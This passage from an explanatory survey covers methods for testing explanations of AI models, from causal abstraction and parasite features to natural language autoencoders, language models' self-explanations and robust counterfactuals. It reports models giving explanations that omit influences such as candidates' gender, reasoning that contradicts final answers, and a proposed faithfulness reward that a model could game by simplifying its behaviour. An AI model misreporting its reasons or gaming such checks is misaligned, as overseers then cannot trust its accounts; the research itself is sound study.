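An unusual state doesn't always invalidate a test. If the next layer's output doesn't depend on a direction, moving along it changes nothing downstream. If later layers use only the sign of a number, changing 2 to 5 is harmless even when real inputs never give 5. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm done by an unusual state depends on the claim being tested. A swap can be good evidence that a direction controls the output but poor evidence of how it normally does so.

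One proposed remedy is to penalize the search when it moves activations away from natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, this made the altered states more natural without reducing the accuracy of the swaps. Its proposers call it an initial step. The penalty reduces the risk of activating a normally inactive pathway but can't rule it out, since even a small move may cross a boundary that natural activations never cross.

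### Several explanations with perfect scores

Suppose the adder has three hidden units that hold a, b and c, and adds them in its last step. To test the hypothesis that it computes a + b first, we replace the values of the first two units together with their values from another input. Every replacement gives the predicted output, so the hypothesis scores 100%. The hypothesis that it computes b + c first also scores 100% when we test it on the last two units, even though the network computes neither sum as an intermediate step.

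Narrowing the swap to a single number doesn't help. If we swap only the sum of the first two units and keep their difference, and our colleague does the same with the last two, both scores stay at 100%. The final output depends only on the total, so no swap in this layer can show that one grouping is right and the other wrong.

*Everything, everywhere, all at once* (Méloux et al., 2025) showed that many algorithms can match the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even for a single algorithm, there may be several ways to match its variables to the network's. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions does not show where in the network a variable is. Locating the variables requires assigning each one its own separate block of the network and testing interventions on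 whole blocks.

Both explanations of the adder seem acceptable if we only want to control the output, because addition gives the same result however we group the digits. This is less reassuring for an auditor who reports that a model "first works out X", since another auditor whose explanation scores equally well may report that it first works out something else.

### When any algorithm fits any network

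A rotation is a restricted way of redescribing activations. Some researchers think networks also encode information in curved or more complicated ways, and nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map, the function that redescribes the activations, can be any reversible function at all. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then match any network, under five assumptions:

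- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right outputs for the task.

The second and third assumptions explain how such a match is possible. Since the activations identify the input completely, a sufficiently complicated map can work out from them what the algorithm would output after a swap. Some state of the network leads to that output, so the map can put the network in that state. For the adder, the map could do the addition and then choose a state that makes the network output 12. The score would be perfect, but it would measure what the map can do.

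Their experiments showed that this can happen in practice, at least in part. They tested a small three-layer network on the task of comparing two pairs. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stores the two answers. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, and this apparent finding disappeared. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random parameters.

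They also tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another. If Kristi and Juana find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the start. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's ability.

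That difference seems to favour linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share the intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did, so it too may have computed part of the answer.

### Replies to the proof

The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, it did badly. A map that captured how the model handles names in general should have worked on the new names too. This suggests a stricter test, in which the test pairs differ systematically from the training pairs.

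In their reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that, with no limit on the maps, every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense. They still think this notion is useful, because the match gives real control over the network, at least in principle. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new circumstances. If a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by the algorithm that psychologists proposed, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows once she can tell up from down. If she can't, she probably learned a narrower method.

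In work from 2025, variables found with linear maps helped to predict how language models would behave on variants of a task. One task was to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and the variants changed the currency, for example from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. There would be no reason to expect a contrived map to help with prediction after the currency changed.

Geiger and colleagues also emphasise how hard Sutter, Minder and colleagues found it to learn the required maps. That is true of one of the three algorithms tried on the pairs task. Its first step was to copy the first object, and its score never rose much above 50%. The non-linear maps reached nearly perfect scores for the other two algorithms, so the difficulty of learning maps offers limited protection.

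The reply also leaves open the hard question of which new cases a good explanation must predict. For the mango sentences, it is reasonable to expect the explanation to hold for different names. It is less clear whether it should hold in a different language or after the model is trained further. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to vary with the system and with what people want to explain.

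### False matches with linear maps

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a search restricted to linear maps can still find variables the network doesn't use, which the restriction was meant to prevent. The paper starts from a rule that no English speaker follows: use a singular verb after a male subject and a plural verb after a female one, as in "the woman next to the counter are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule either, so a search for the variable behind it should fail.

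Adding numbers to their example shows how it can succeed. One unit records the subject's gender as −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and nothing later in the network uses it. Another unit makes the verb plural if its value is above zero. "Man" and "woman" are both singular, so this unit is −1 for both. The average of the two units is then −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman.

Swapping the woman's average into the man's run, while keeping the difference between the units, raises both activations by 2. The verb unit goes from −1 to 1, and the model writes "are". Swapping the man's average into the woman's run lowers the verb unit to −3, and the verb stays singular. The subject's gender never affects the verb when the network runs normally, but the swaps make gender appear to control it. The average combines a direction that separates the inputs with another that affects the output, and only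 the swap connects them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature.

They prove that an invertible linear map can always create such a link if the network has a separating direction and a steering direction, and the groups of activations are far enough apart. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In a language model with a billion parameters, they found the link for the gender rule using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

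Nobody would believe the gender rule, so finding it does little harm. Their second case is more serious because it comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tasks that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025 for comparing methods of this kind. For one task, two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues propose that a model might keep a variable for the carried 1. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units digits add up to 11, so we carry 1 to the tens. If we swap in "no carry" from 18 + 11, the model should output 81.

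Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, gets over 99% of these sums right, yet the benchmark's tests with rotations found no carry variable in it. Llama may add in some other way, or it may store the carry in a form that rotations miss. Swaps made with the slightly more flexible map seemed to support the second explanation, since they changed the tens digit as predicted much more reliably.

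Sutter, Yao and colleagues give reasons to doubt it. First, they moved activations around the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. By contrast, for ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does handle, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. Second, they could use the same difference between carry and no carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do.

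The third reason is that Llama hardly relies on the plane. Removing it lowered accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%. However, the plane may contribute slightly, because removing random planes left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a spread of only 0.13 points. Its role could also be larger than the drop suggests if backup components compensate for its removal, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

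They define a feature as a parasite if its two directions operate independently in the network, but they have no exact test for independence. For gender and verbs, they rely on knowing English. For carrying, the answer depends on how Llama adds, which the experiment was meant to find out. Checking where ordinary inputs lie, as well as what the swaps do, is still useful because a high swap accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

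### Putting activations into words

All these methods can only look for a variable that somebody has already proposed. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, produce the proposals automatically. They use two adapted copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, writes a short English description of an activation. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

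The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than always predicting the mean scores 0. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8, each for a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, argues that this score can't show that a description is a correct explanation. Imagine a description which states that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation. The second makes a claim about what it does. The argument then runs as follows:

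1. The score depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. To rebuild an activation, it is enough to know which one it is.
3. A false claim about what the activation does can therefore score as well as a true one, if its wording leads the reconstructor to the same place.
4. So a high score doesn't show that the claim is true.

The developers took measurements that are relevant to the third step. They removed single claims about the input text from descriptions and recorded how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing a true claim did more damage than removing a false one, so the score contains some information about truth. But removing a false claim related to the text did more damage than removing an unrelated one, as one would expect if the score rewards nearness. The results were noisy, and the rate of invented details did not fall during training. None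 of the removed claims concerned what the model was doing with the text, the kind of claim that matters most for an explanation.

Šekrst and Geld compare this with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers' analysis suggested that the model first arrived at "Texas" and then at "Austin". When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This was a real test of the explanation, because the answer would probably not have changed in that way if the explanation had been wrong.

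An autoencoder's descriptions of a model's activations can pass a counterfactual test. When Claude was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to end the second with "rabbit". The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. The second line then ended with "mouse" about half the time. The developers still recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means, so the dispute is partly about how people will read them. Anthropic's announcement described the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, and a regulator who has read only the announcement may treat a description as an admission by the model.

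Šekrst and Geld propose making the "mouse" test routine. Researchers would edit the part of a description about what the activation does, then rebuild the activation from the edited description. If the edit makes no difference to the rebuilt activation, the score was never evidence for that part. If it does make a difference, they would steer the model with that difference and check whether its behaviour changes as the description predicts. Šekrst and Geld would also show the identifying and explanatory parts separately, and label the explanatory part a hypothesis until it passes the test.

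A passed test can still have more than one explanation. In another of the developers' tests, changing "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalised" changed the model's choices. The developers took this as evidence of an underlying belief, but the edit may have worked like an extra instruction in the prompt. The same doubt applies to descriptions of a model as believing that someone is testing it. The activation behaves as expected when researchers make a prompt more or less realistic, but so would an activation that only responded to artificial wording. To distinguish the two, researchers would need prompts that should affect them differently, such as an oddly worded request with convincing evidence that it comes from a real user.

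## Language models' own accounts of what would have changed their answers

A language model can describe its decisions in English when asked, without a separate verbaliser. Suppose an employer's model outputs "not recommended" for our job applicant, who has four years of experience and no certificate. The employer can ask the model to edit her application so that it would have recommended her, which produces a counterfactual input. He can also ask for its reasons, and might read that she has too little experience. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, he can read that too.

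Each of these accounts makes claims about runs of the model that haven't happened. The edited application comes with the claim that the model would output "recommended" for it. "Too little experience" implies that more experience would have helped and, by omission, that her gender made no difference. The written reasoning implies that the verdict would have changed if an earlier step had come out differently. The employer should test these claims by running the model again, because a plausible account may be unfaithful.

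### Asking the model for the edit

Wachter and colleagues' search method runs the model after every step, so it detects when the output has changed. A language model that writes its own counterfactual has to predict how it would respond to the edited input. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured how well seven models do this.

Judging whether an edit is minimal requires knowing the smallest edit that changes the model's answer, which nobody knows for free text. Mayne and colleagues therefore used three datasets with few enough possible records to run a model on all of them. In one, 80 ages and 24 levels of education give 1,920 possible people, and the model was asked whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. The answers show every edit that changes the model's output, whether or not the answers are correct about real people.

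The researchers then asked the model to revise each record so that it would have given the other answer. In one prompt, they set no limit on the changes. In a second, they asked for the smallest change that would work and told the model to measure distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range, then averaging over the features. House sizes range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so enlarging a house from 2,000 to 4,000 square feet is a change of 2,000/9,500, or 0.21. If the other three features stay the same, the distance is 0.05. The overshoot of a valid edit is its distance minus that of the nearest valid edit.

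The table averages the results over the seven models, except for the last column, which gives the best model's score.

| Question | Valid, no limit | Overshoot | Valid, smallest edit requested | Overshoot | Exactly minimal, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000? (2 features) | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 | 31.5% |
| House price above $1.5 million? (4 features) | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 | 23.9% |
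| Heart disease? (4 features) | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 | 19.0% |

With no limit on their size, the edits nearly always changed the model's answer, though DeepSeek-R1 70B's did so only 77.5% of the time on house prices. But the edits were often too large to explain anything. When OpenAI's o3 had to edit a house's details so that it would value the house above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the data, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

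When the prompt asked for the smallest edit, the models usually changed too little to alter their predictions. The few edits that did alter them were close to minimal, mostly because the original record was already near the decision boundary. The invalid edits could do more harm than the oversized ones. A doctor who reads that slightly lower blood pressure would have changed a model's prediction of heart disease may act on that claim, even though the model would still have made the same prediction.

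A boundary that moves with the wording of the question seems to explain few of Llama 3.3's failed edits. Mayne and colleagues put the income question to it in 50 different wordings, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under all 50. Trouble with the distance formula might explain some failures by the four models without extended reasoning, which correctly picked the nearest of four houses to a given one only 58% to 72% of the time. But o3 always picked the right house, and its minimal edits still failed more often than they worked.

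A third possibility is that the models don't try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B handled distances well but never tried to predict its own answer for the edited house. It often referred to the boundary of some other model that it couldn't inspect. When Mayne and colleagues gave it a six-step plan that required such predictions for at least five candidates, validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of the predictions seemed to be wrong. They point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would output in a separate conversation. The evidence for this cause comes from one model, so it is suggestive at best.

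If a model could run a fresh copy of itself on each candidate edit, it could test whether the edit changes the answer. It would then find edits through a search like that of Wachter and colleagues, and the accuracy of those edits would no longer depend on how well the model can predict its own answers.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models for the smallest realistic change to a medical exam case that would lead to a particular different answer. Of 900 attempts, 228 passed. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table, because edits also had to be plausible and limited in scope, and language models judged plausibility without any check by clinicians. One successful edit changed the patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, which doubled the correct dose of a blood thinner. Anyone who knew the dosing formula could have written that edit, so it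 is evidence of medical knowledge more than of self-knowledge.

### Comparing stated reasons with effective ones

A statement of reasons doesn't name an altered input, so whoever tests it has to choose the inputs. *Walk the Talk?* changes one concept at a time to find which ones affect a model's answers, then compares these with the concepts that the model's explanations mention.

In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

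To measure this more generally, a second language model lists the concepts in a question and writes versions with one concept changed or removed. The researchers collect 50 responses to each version and calculate two numbers for every concept:

- Its effect is how far the distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.
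- Its mention rate is the share of explanations that present it as a reason for the answer.

Faithfulness is then the correlation between the two numbers across concepts. It is high if the explanations mostly mention the concepts with large effects. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man have volunteered for a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to decide who is incompetent. These are the results for GPT-4o:

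| Concept | Effect | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation between these two columns is −0.5. The paper reports −0.34 because its statistical method also draws on the other questions, since three concepts are too few for a stable estimate. Even then, the 90% interval runs from −0.92 to 0.28.

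GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and cited the ambiguity of the question. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, it frequently picked the man who had asked for help, although the question was no clearer. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered caution that the model acquired in safety training, and its explanations didn't include this.

In a medical case about a young woman with an eating disorder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07 on its answer, but never her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect (0.32).

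On questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 had the highest overall score, 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. It also scored highest on medical questions. These rankings are weak evidence because each is based on 30 questions and the intervals overlap widely. A single score also doesn't show which influences a model's explanations conceal. GPT-3.5's explanations more often concealed social bias, while GPT-4o's more often concealed safety-trained caution, and an employer would probably worry more about the bias.

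The mention rate also doesn't measure whether an explanation gets the direction of an effect right. If a model marked our applicant down for her age but wrote that her maturity was an advantage, the explanation would get full credit for mentioning age.

### Predicting the next answer

An explanation that gets the direction wrong should mislead anyone who uses it to predict the model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. It measures simulatability, or how well an observer with an explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs.

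They chose real records as the other inputs because changing one concept at a time ignores combinations and can produce impossible cases. When they applied the method of *Walk the Talk?* to records of cancer patients, it produced a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after the age of 40. Their own test works as follows:

1. A model reads a record, answers a yes-or-no question about it, and explains the answer.
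2. The researchers pick a second record from the same data that differs in at most two features.
3. A predictor, which is another language model, sees the first record, the answer and the second record, and predicts the model's answer to the second.
4. The predictor makes another prediction, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The researchers run the model on the second record and score both predictions.

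Let A₀ be the predictors' accuracy without explanations and A₁ their accuracy with them. The normalized simulatability gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The gain is the net share of the predictors' errors that the explanations remove. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, or 9.55 of a possible 27.50 points, so the gain is 34.7%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, zero would mean the explanations didn't help, and a negative gain would mean they made the predictions worse.

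The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of records from seven datasets, averaging over five predictors. Every model had a positive overall gain, from 11.0% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models did better within the Qwen family but not among the leading commercial models.

Some of this gain comes from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they expected the second record to change the answer too often. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. Explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%. Accuracy rose by about 5 points for the two strongest predictors and by 11 or 12 for the others, so an observer who already predicts well might learn little from the explanations.

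### Whether the model knows more than an outsider

An explanation unrelated to how the model reached its answer could still help, just by making that answer look well founded. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations gave a higher gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

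In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on how recently she had joined, and Sonnet on her low pay and junior post, given her age and degree. In a second record, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' second answers right when given each model's own explanation, and wrong when given the other model's.

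Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent but small, since the substitutes achieved about nine-tenths of the gain in most families. That nine-tenths may still be informative, because two models that give the same answer may have similar reasons. Each substitute came from a model explaining its own answer rather than the first model's. An outsider who had studied hundreds of the first model's answers might do better.

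### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Explanations can help on average even if many of them do harm. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. About 15% of the explanations from the smallest Qwen model met this definition, as did 6% to 9% of those from the commercial models. The label is a little too strong, because all five predictors might also have been wrong without the explanation.

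In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car has lost its brakes. It can go straight into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. The men and women have matching occupations. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to go straight, explaining that a car shouldn't swerve into pedestrians when the number of deaths is the same. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing, both models chose to swerve.

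The principle the models had given applies equally to both versions, so it can't have determined their choices. On such ethical dilemmas, the average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on questions about diabetes. The gain was negative for several small models, as low as −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B. The overall figure of 35% is therefore a poor guide for someone who wants to use a model for ethical decisions.

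On the income question, however, changes to education and occupation were more likely than other changes to produce a highly misleading explanation, while changes to race, sex or age were not. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures reflect how hard it is to put complicated reasoning into words, rather than an attempt to hide bias.

Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model's answers can be partly random. For Qwen 3 32B, a predictor that knew the model's most common answer to every question would reach a gain of only 77.8%. The measured gain was 35.6%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

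### Why the two studies can both be right

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found that language models can't identify where their answers change. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that models' explanations of their answers help to predict when those answers will change. These findings can both hold because identifying where an answer changes requires much more precise knowledge.

Suppose a language model follows our bank's rule, approving a loan when income and savings add up to at least 7. It refuses an applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2, and explains that her savings are too low. Someone who reads this explanation and has to predict the answer for an applicant with the same income but savings of 6 will correctly guess "approved", so the explanation is useful even though it gives no threshold. To give the minimal edit to her savings, however, the model has to know that the threshold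 at her income is 4. An edit to 3.5 would be invalid, and an edit to 6 would be larger than necessary.

The data in the two studies differ in the same way. The test of edits used single years of age, while the test of explanations used broad age bands, such as 25 to 54, so a change to a feature was usually large. The second study also scores explanations by how much they improve predictions. Predictors given GPT-5.2's explanations were still wrong almost one time in five, and many of those errors could lie near the boundary, where every minimal edit has to be.

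The gain for Qwen 3 32B fell steadily as the researchers let the second record differ from the first in more features, up to five. An explanation that helps with similar cases may therefore be a poor guide to very different ones.

The two studies have no models in common, and the second used newer ones. Some of the difference in results may be due to progress, but the only way to find out how much is to run both tests on the same models.

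### Planting errors in the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, this reasoning was less useful for predicting the models' behaviour than the explanations written for users. The reasoning was more than five times as long on average, which may have made the important parts harder to find.

Since written reasoning is supposed to lead to the answer, one can also test it by changing the reasoning, leaving the question alone, and seeing whether the answer changes to match. This resembles an interchange intervention, but on text instead of activations. Han, Lee and Do (2026) did this in *RFEval* with 7,186 problems in seven subjects. For each problem, they had o3 write plausible but flawed reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. They inserted it at the start of a model's own reasoning, as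 if the model had written it, and let the model continue.

They count the model as faithful on a problem if it meets three conditions:

1. In an ordinary run, its reasoning, explanation and answer all support the same conclusion.
2. The same is true of the run with the planted text, except that the model may depart from an earlier conclusion if it identifies what was wrong with it.
3. The planted text changes the conclusion of the model's continued reasoning, or its final answer, or both.

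They leave out problems where the planted text supports the conclusion that the model had already reached, since no change would be expected there.

To see how the conditions work, suppose a model correctly adds 27 and 64 to get 91. The planted text forgets to carry the 1 and arrives at 81. The model might continue in several ways:

| Continued reasoning | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "So the total is 81." | 81 | Faithful, though wrong |
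| "So the total is 81." | 91 | Unfaithful, because the answer contradicts the reasoning |
| "I forgot to carry the 1, so the total is 91." | 91 | Unfaithful, because the planted text changed nothing |

The last result is odd, because a model that notices an error, points it out and corrects it has done what most users would want, and its written reasoning explains its answer. It fails only because the third condition requires a change.

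Across twelve openly available models, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Open corrections can't account for most of these, because the most common failure was a contradiction in the run with the planted text, as in the second row. Qwen 3 32B had the highest share of faithful results, at 73%, and Magistral Small the lowest, at 26%. OpenAI's gpt-oss models often failed by moving towards another conclusion as soon as the planted text ended, without mentioning the flaw. The Qwen and DeepSeek models more often followed the flawed reasoning for a while and then gave an answer that didn't match it.

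The models were faithful on only 24% of programming problems and 28% of mathematical ones, compared with 70% of legal ones. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the nature of the problems. A model has to correct a mathematical error for the solution to work, and it often does so silently. In law, several arguments may be defensible, so a model can follow the planted one without contradicting itself.

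Accuracy was almost unrelated to faithfulness once the researchers allowed for differences between models and subjects. A model can follow its reasoning to a wrong answer, or give the right answer when its reasoning points to a wrong one.

The planted text is also unlike what the model would normally write, so it may put the model in an unusual state, as swapped activations can. A model that ignores a planted error may still rely on its own reasoning when nobody has edited it. The test is therefore better evidence about how models respond to flawed reasoning than about how often their ordinary reasoning determines their answers.

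### Training models to give accurate accounts

Training rewards correct answers far more directly than accurate accounts of them. Han and colleagues compared versions of the same model from different stages of training and found signs that this makes a difference. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate complete examples of reasoning and answers, while the reinforcement learning that often follows mainly rewards correct final answers in the right format.

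| Stage of training | MiMo-7B: faithful | Olmo-3-7B: faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59% | 66% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 60% | 61% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 46% | 51% |

They also scored reasoning from four DeepSeek models using a public training project's reward for well-organised steps. Reasoning that contradicted itself or the answer scored slightly higher on average than consistent reasoning (0.67 compared with 0.63). Such a reward does not train a model to keep its reasoning and its answer in agreement.

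Mayne, Kang and colleagues also tested successive versions of Olmo 3 and found the opposite trend. Normalized gain rose during the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, and reached 34.3% in the most heavily trained version. Both results can hold because they concern different texts. Reinforcement learning might make a model better at silently correcting planted errors, which lowers its RFEval score, while also making it better at explaining its ordinary answers to users. Since only one or two families of models were tested, either trend may also be specific to how those models were trained.

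A more direct approach is to reward the accuracy of the account itself. Mayne, Kang and colleagues cite several groups that have fine-tuned models to report internal information more accurately. One of these, Plunkett and colleagues, reported in 2025 that language models can describe complex processes behind their decisions and that training improves the descriptions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues think such improvements may carry over to explanations in general. They suggest using their normalized gain as a training reward, but have not tried it.

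The reward would be easy to compute, since it needs only a predictor and some pairs of records. But a model could increase it either by learning to describe its existing behaviour better or by changing its behaviour to fit a simple description. A hiring model that rejected everyone with less than ten years of experience, and said so, would be perfectly predictable but useless for finding good applicants. Some simplification might be welcome, since an employer may prefer a model that can state the rules it follows. Rewarding correct answers as well would limit the loss of accuracy.

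The model might also learn phrases that help one particular predictor guess correctly but would be uninformative to a person. Natural language autoencoders have a similar weakness. Anyone training a model this way would need to test it with people and with predictors not used in training. The test should also include the kinds of question on which explanations now fail. Moral dilemmas make up only a seventh of the 7,000 pairs, so a model could raise its average considerably without explaining its choices in those dilemmas any more accurately.

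## Testing explanations for stability, correctness and use to people

Suppose the bank tells our loan applicant that it would have approved her if she had earned $50,000. She might wonder whether that will still be true next year, whether the model based its decision on her income, and whether knowing this helps her. A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A bank that told every applicant to earn a million dollars would be giving stable and true advice that hardly anyone could use. An explanation can also help its users while being false, like the heat maps Jacovi and Goldberg imagined.

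### Three kinds of stability

Researchers call a counterfactual explanation robust if it holds up when something else changes slightly. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, survey methods for achieving this and sort them by what changes. Three of their categories matter most here:

- **Input changes.** Two nearly identical people who get the same decision should get similar explanations.
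- **Retraining.** A counterfactual input should stay valid after a small update to the model, for example when the bank trains it again on newer data.
- **Model multiplicity.** A counterfactual input should also be valid for other models that predict equally well.

Many models can reach almost the same accuracy while relying on different features. This is called model multiplicity, or the Rashomon effect (Vidal and Ferry, 2026, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*). A bank may have picked one of these models for no particular reason, and *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) argues that its customers should not suffer for that choice.

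An explainer that always returns the nearest valid input is hard to make robust to input changes. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income of at least $50,000 or savings of at least $40,000. Two customers each have savings of $20,000, but one earns $30,100 and the other $29,900. The nearest approval for the first is to earn $19,900 more, and for the second it is to save $20,000 more. A $200 difference in income changes the advice, although either option would work for either customer. An explainer that returns only the nearest approval has to switch from one option to the other at some point. Giving both customers both options could avoid the problem.

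### Two models that almost agree

Our applicant's bank approves a loan when income plus savings is at least 7. Suppose it retrains its model, and the new one approves when

0.9 × income + 1.1 × savings ≥ 7.

On a graph, the two boundaries are straight lines that cross where income and savings are both 3.5. If few past customers fell in the narrow gaps between the lines, the two models predict repayment about equally well.

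The applicant has an income of 3 and savings of 2, so the bank would refuse her under either model. Under the old model, an income of 5 would have been enough. If she reaches it and applies again, her new score is 0.9 × 5 + 1.1 × 2 = 6.7, and the bank refuses her. Raising her income to 4 and her savings to 3 would also have been enough under the old model, but scores only 6.9 under the new one. Some changes satisfy the new model but not the old one, so the new model isn't simply stricter. With her income unchanged, savings of 3.91 would be enough under the new model, but her score under the old one would be 3 + 3.91 = 6.91, and the bank would refuse her.

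The nearest approval fails so easily because it lies on the boundary. If the boundary moves even slightly away from the applicant at that point, the approval becomes a refusal. An income of $53,400 satisfies both models, but she needs a rise of $23,400 instead of $20,000 to reach it.

No counterfactual input keeps its label under every possible change to a model. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) therefore defines robustness relative to a chosen set of permitted changes, such as retraining with slightly different data. A counterfactual input is δ-robust if a model drawn at random from the resulting models gives it the same label with probability at least δ. If these are just our two models, each equally likely, an income of $50,000 is 0.5-robust and one of $53,400 is 1-robust.

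### How much farther a robust counterfactual has to go

Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, present a method called CROCE that lets the user set the required level of agreement:

1. Train 40 models, each on a random resample of the training data.
2. For every training record, average the probabilities that the 40 models give to the wanted label.
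3. Train a generative model to learn what records look like at each level of this average.
4. To explain a decision, search for a nearby record that is typical of those where the average is at least γ, a threshold that the user picks.

They tested it on three small datasets. The largest, HELOC, has 10,459 credit records with 23 features. They found counterfactual inputs for a small neural network, then trained 30 new networks on resamples of data the original network had not seen and counted how many gave those inputs the wanted label. The distance between an input and its counterfactual is the sum of the changes in all features, each rescaled so that its range in the training data is 1.

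| Method | Distance | Retrained networks that agree |
|---|---|---|
| PPCEF (realistic, but not designed to be robust) | 1.79 | 65% |
| BetaRCE | 1.86 | 79% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.7 | 2.20 | 93% |
| CROCE, γ = 0.9 | 3.25 | 98% |
| RobX, tuned for robustness | 3.35 | 97% |

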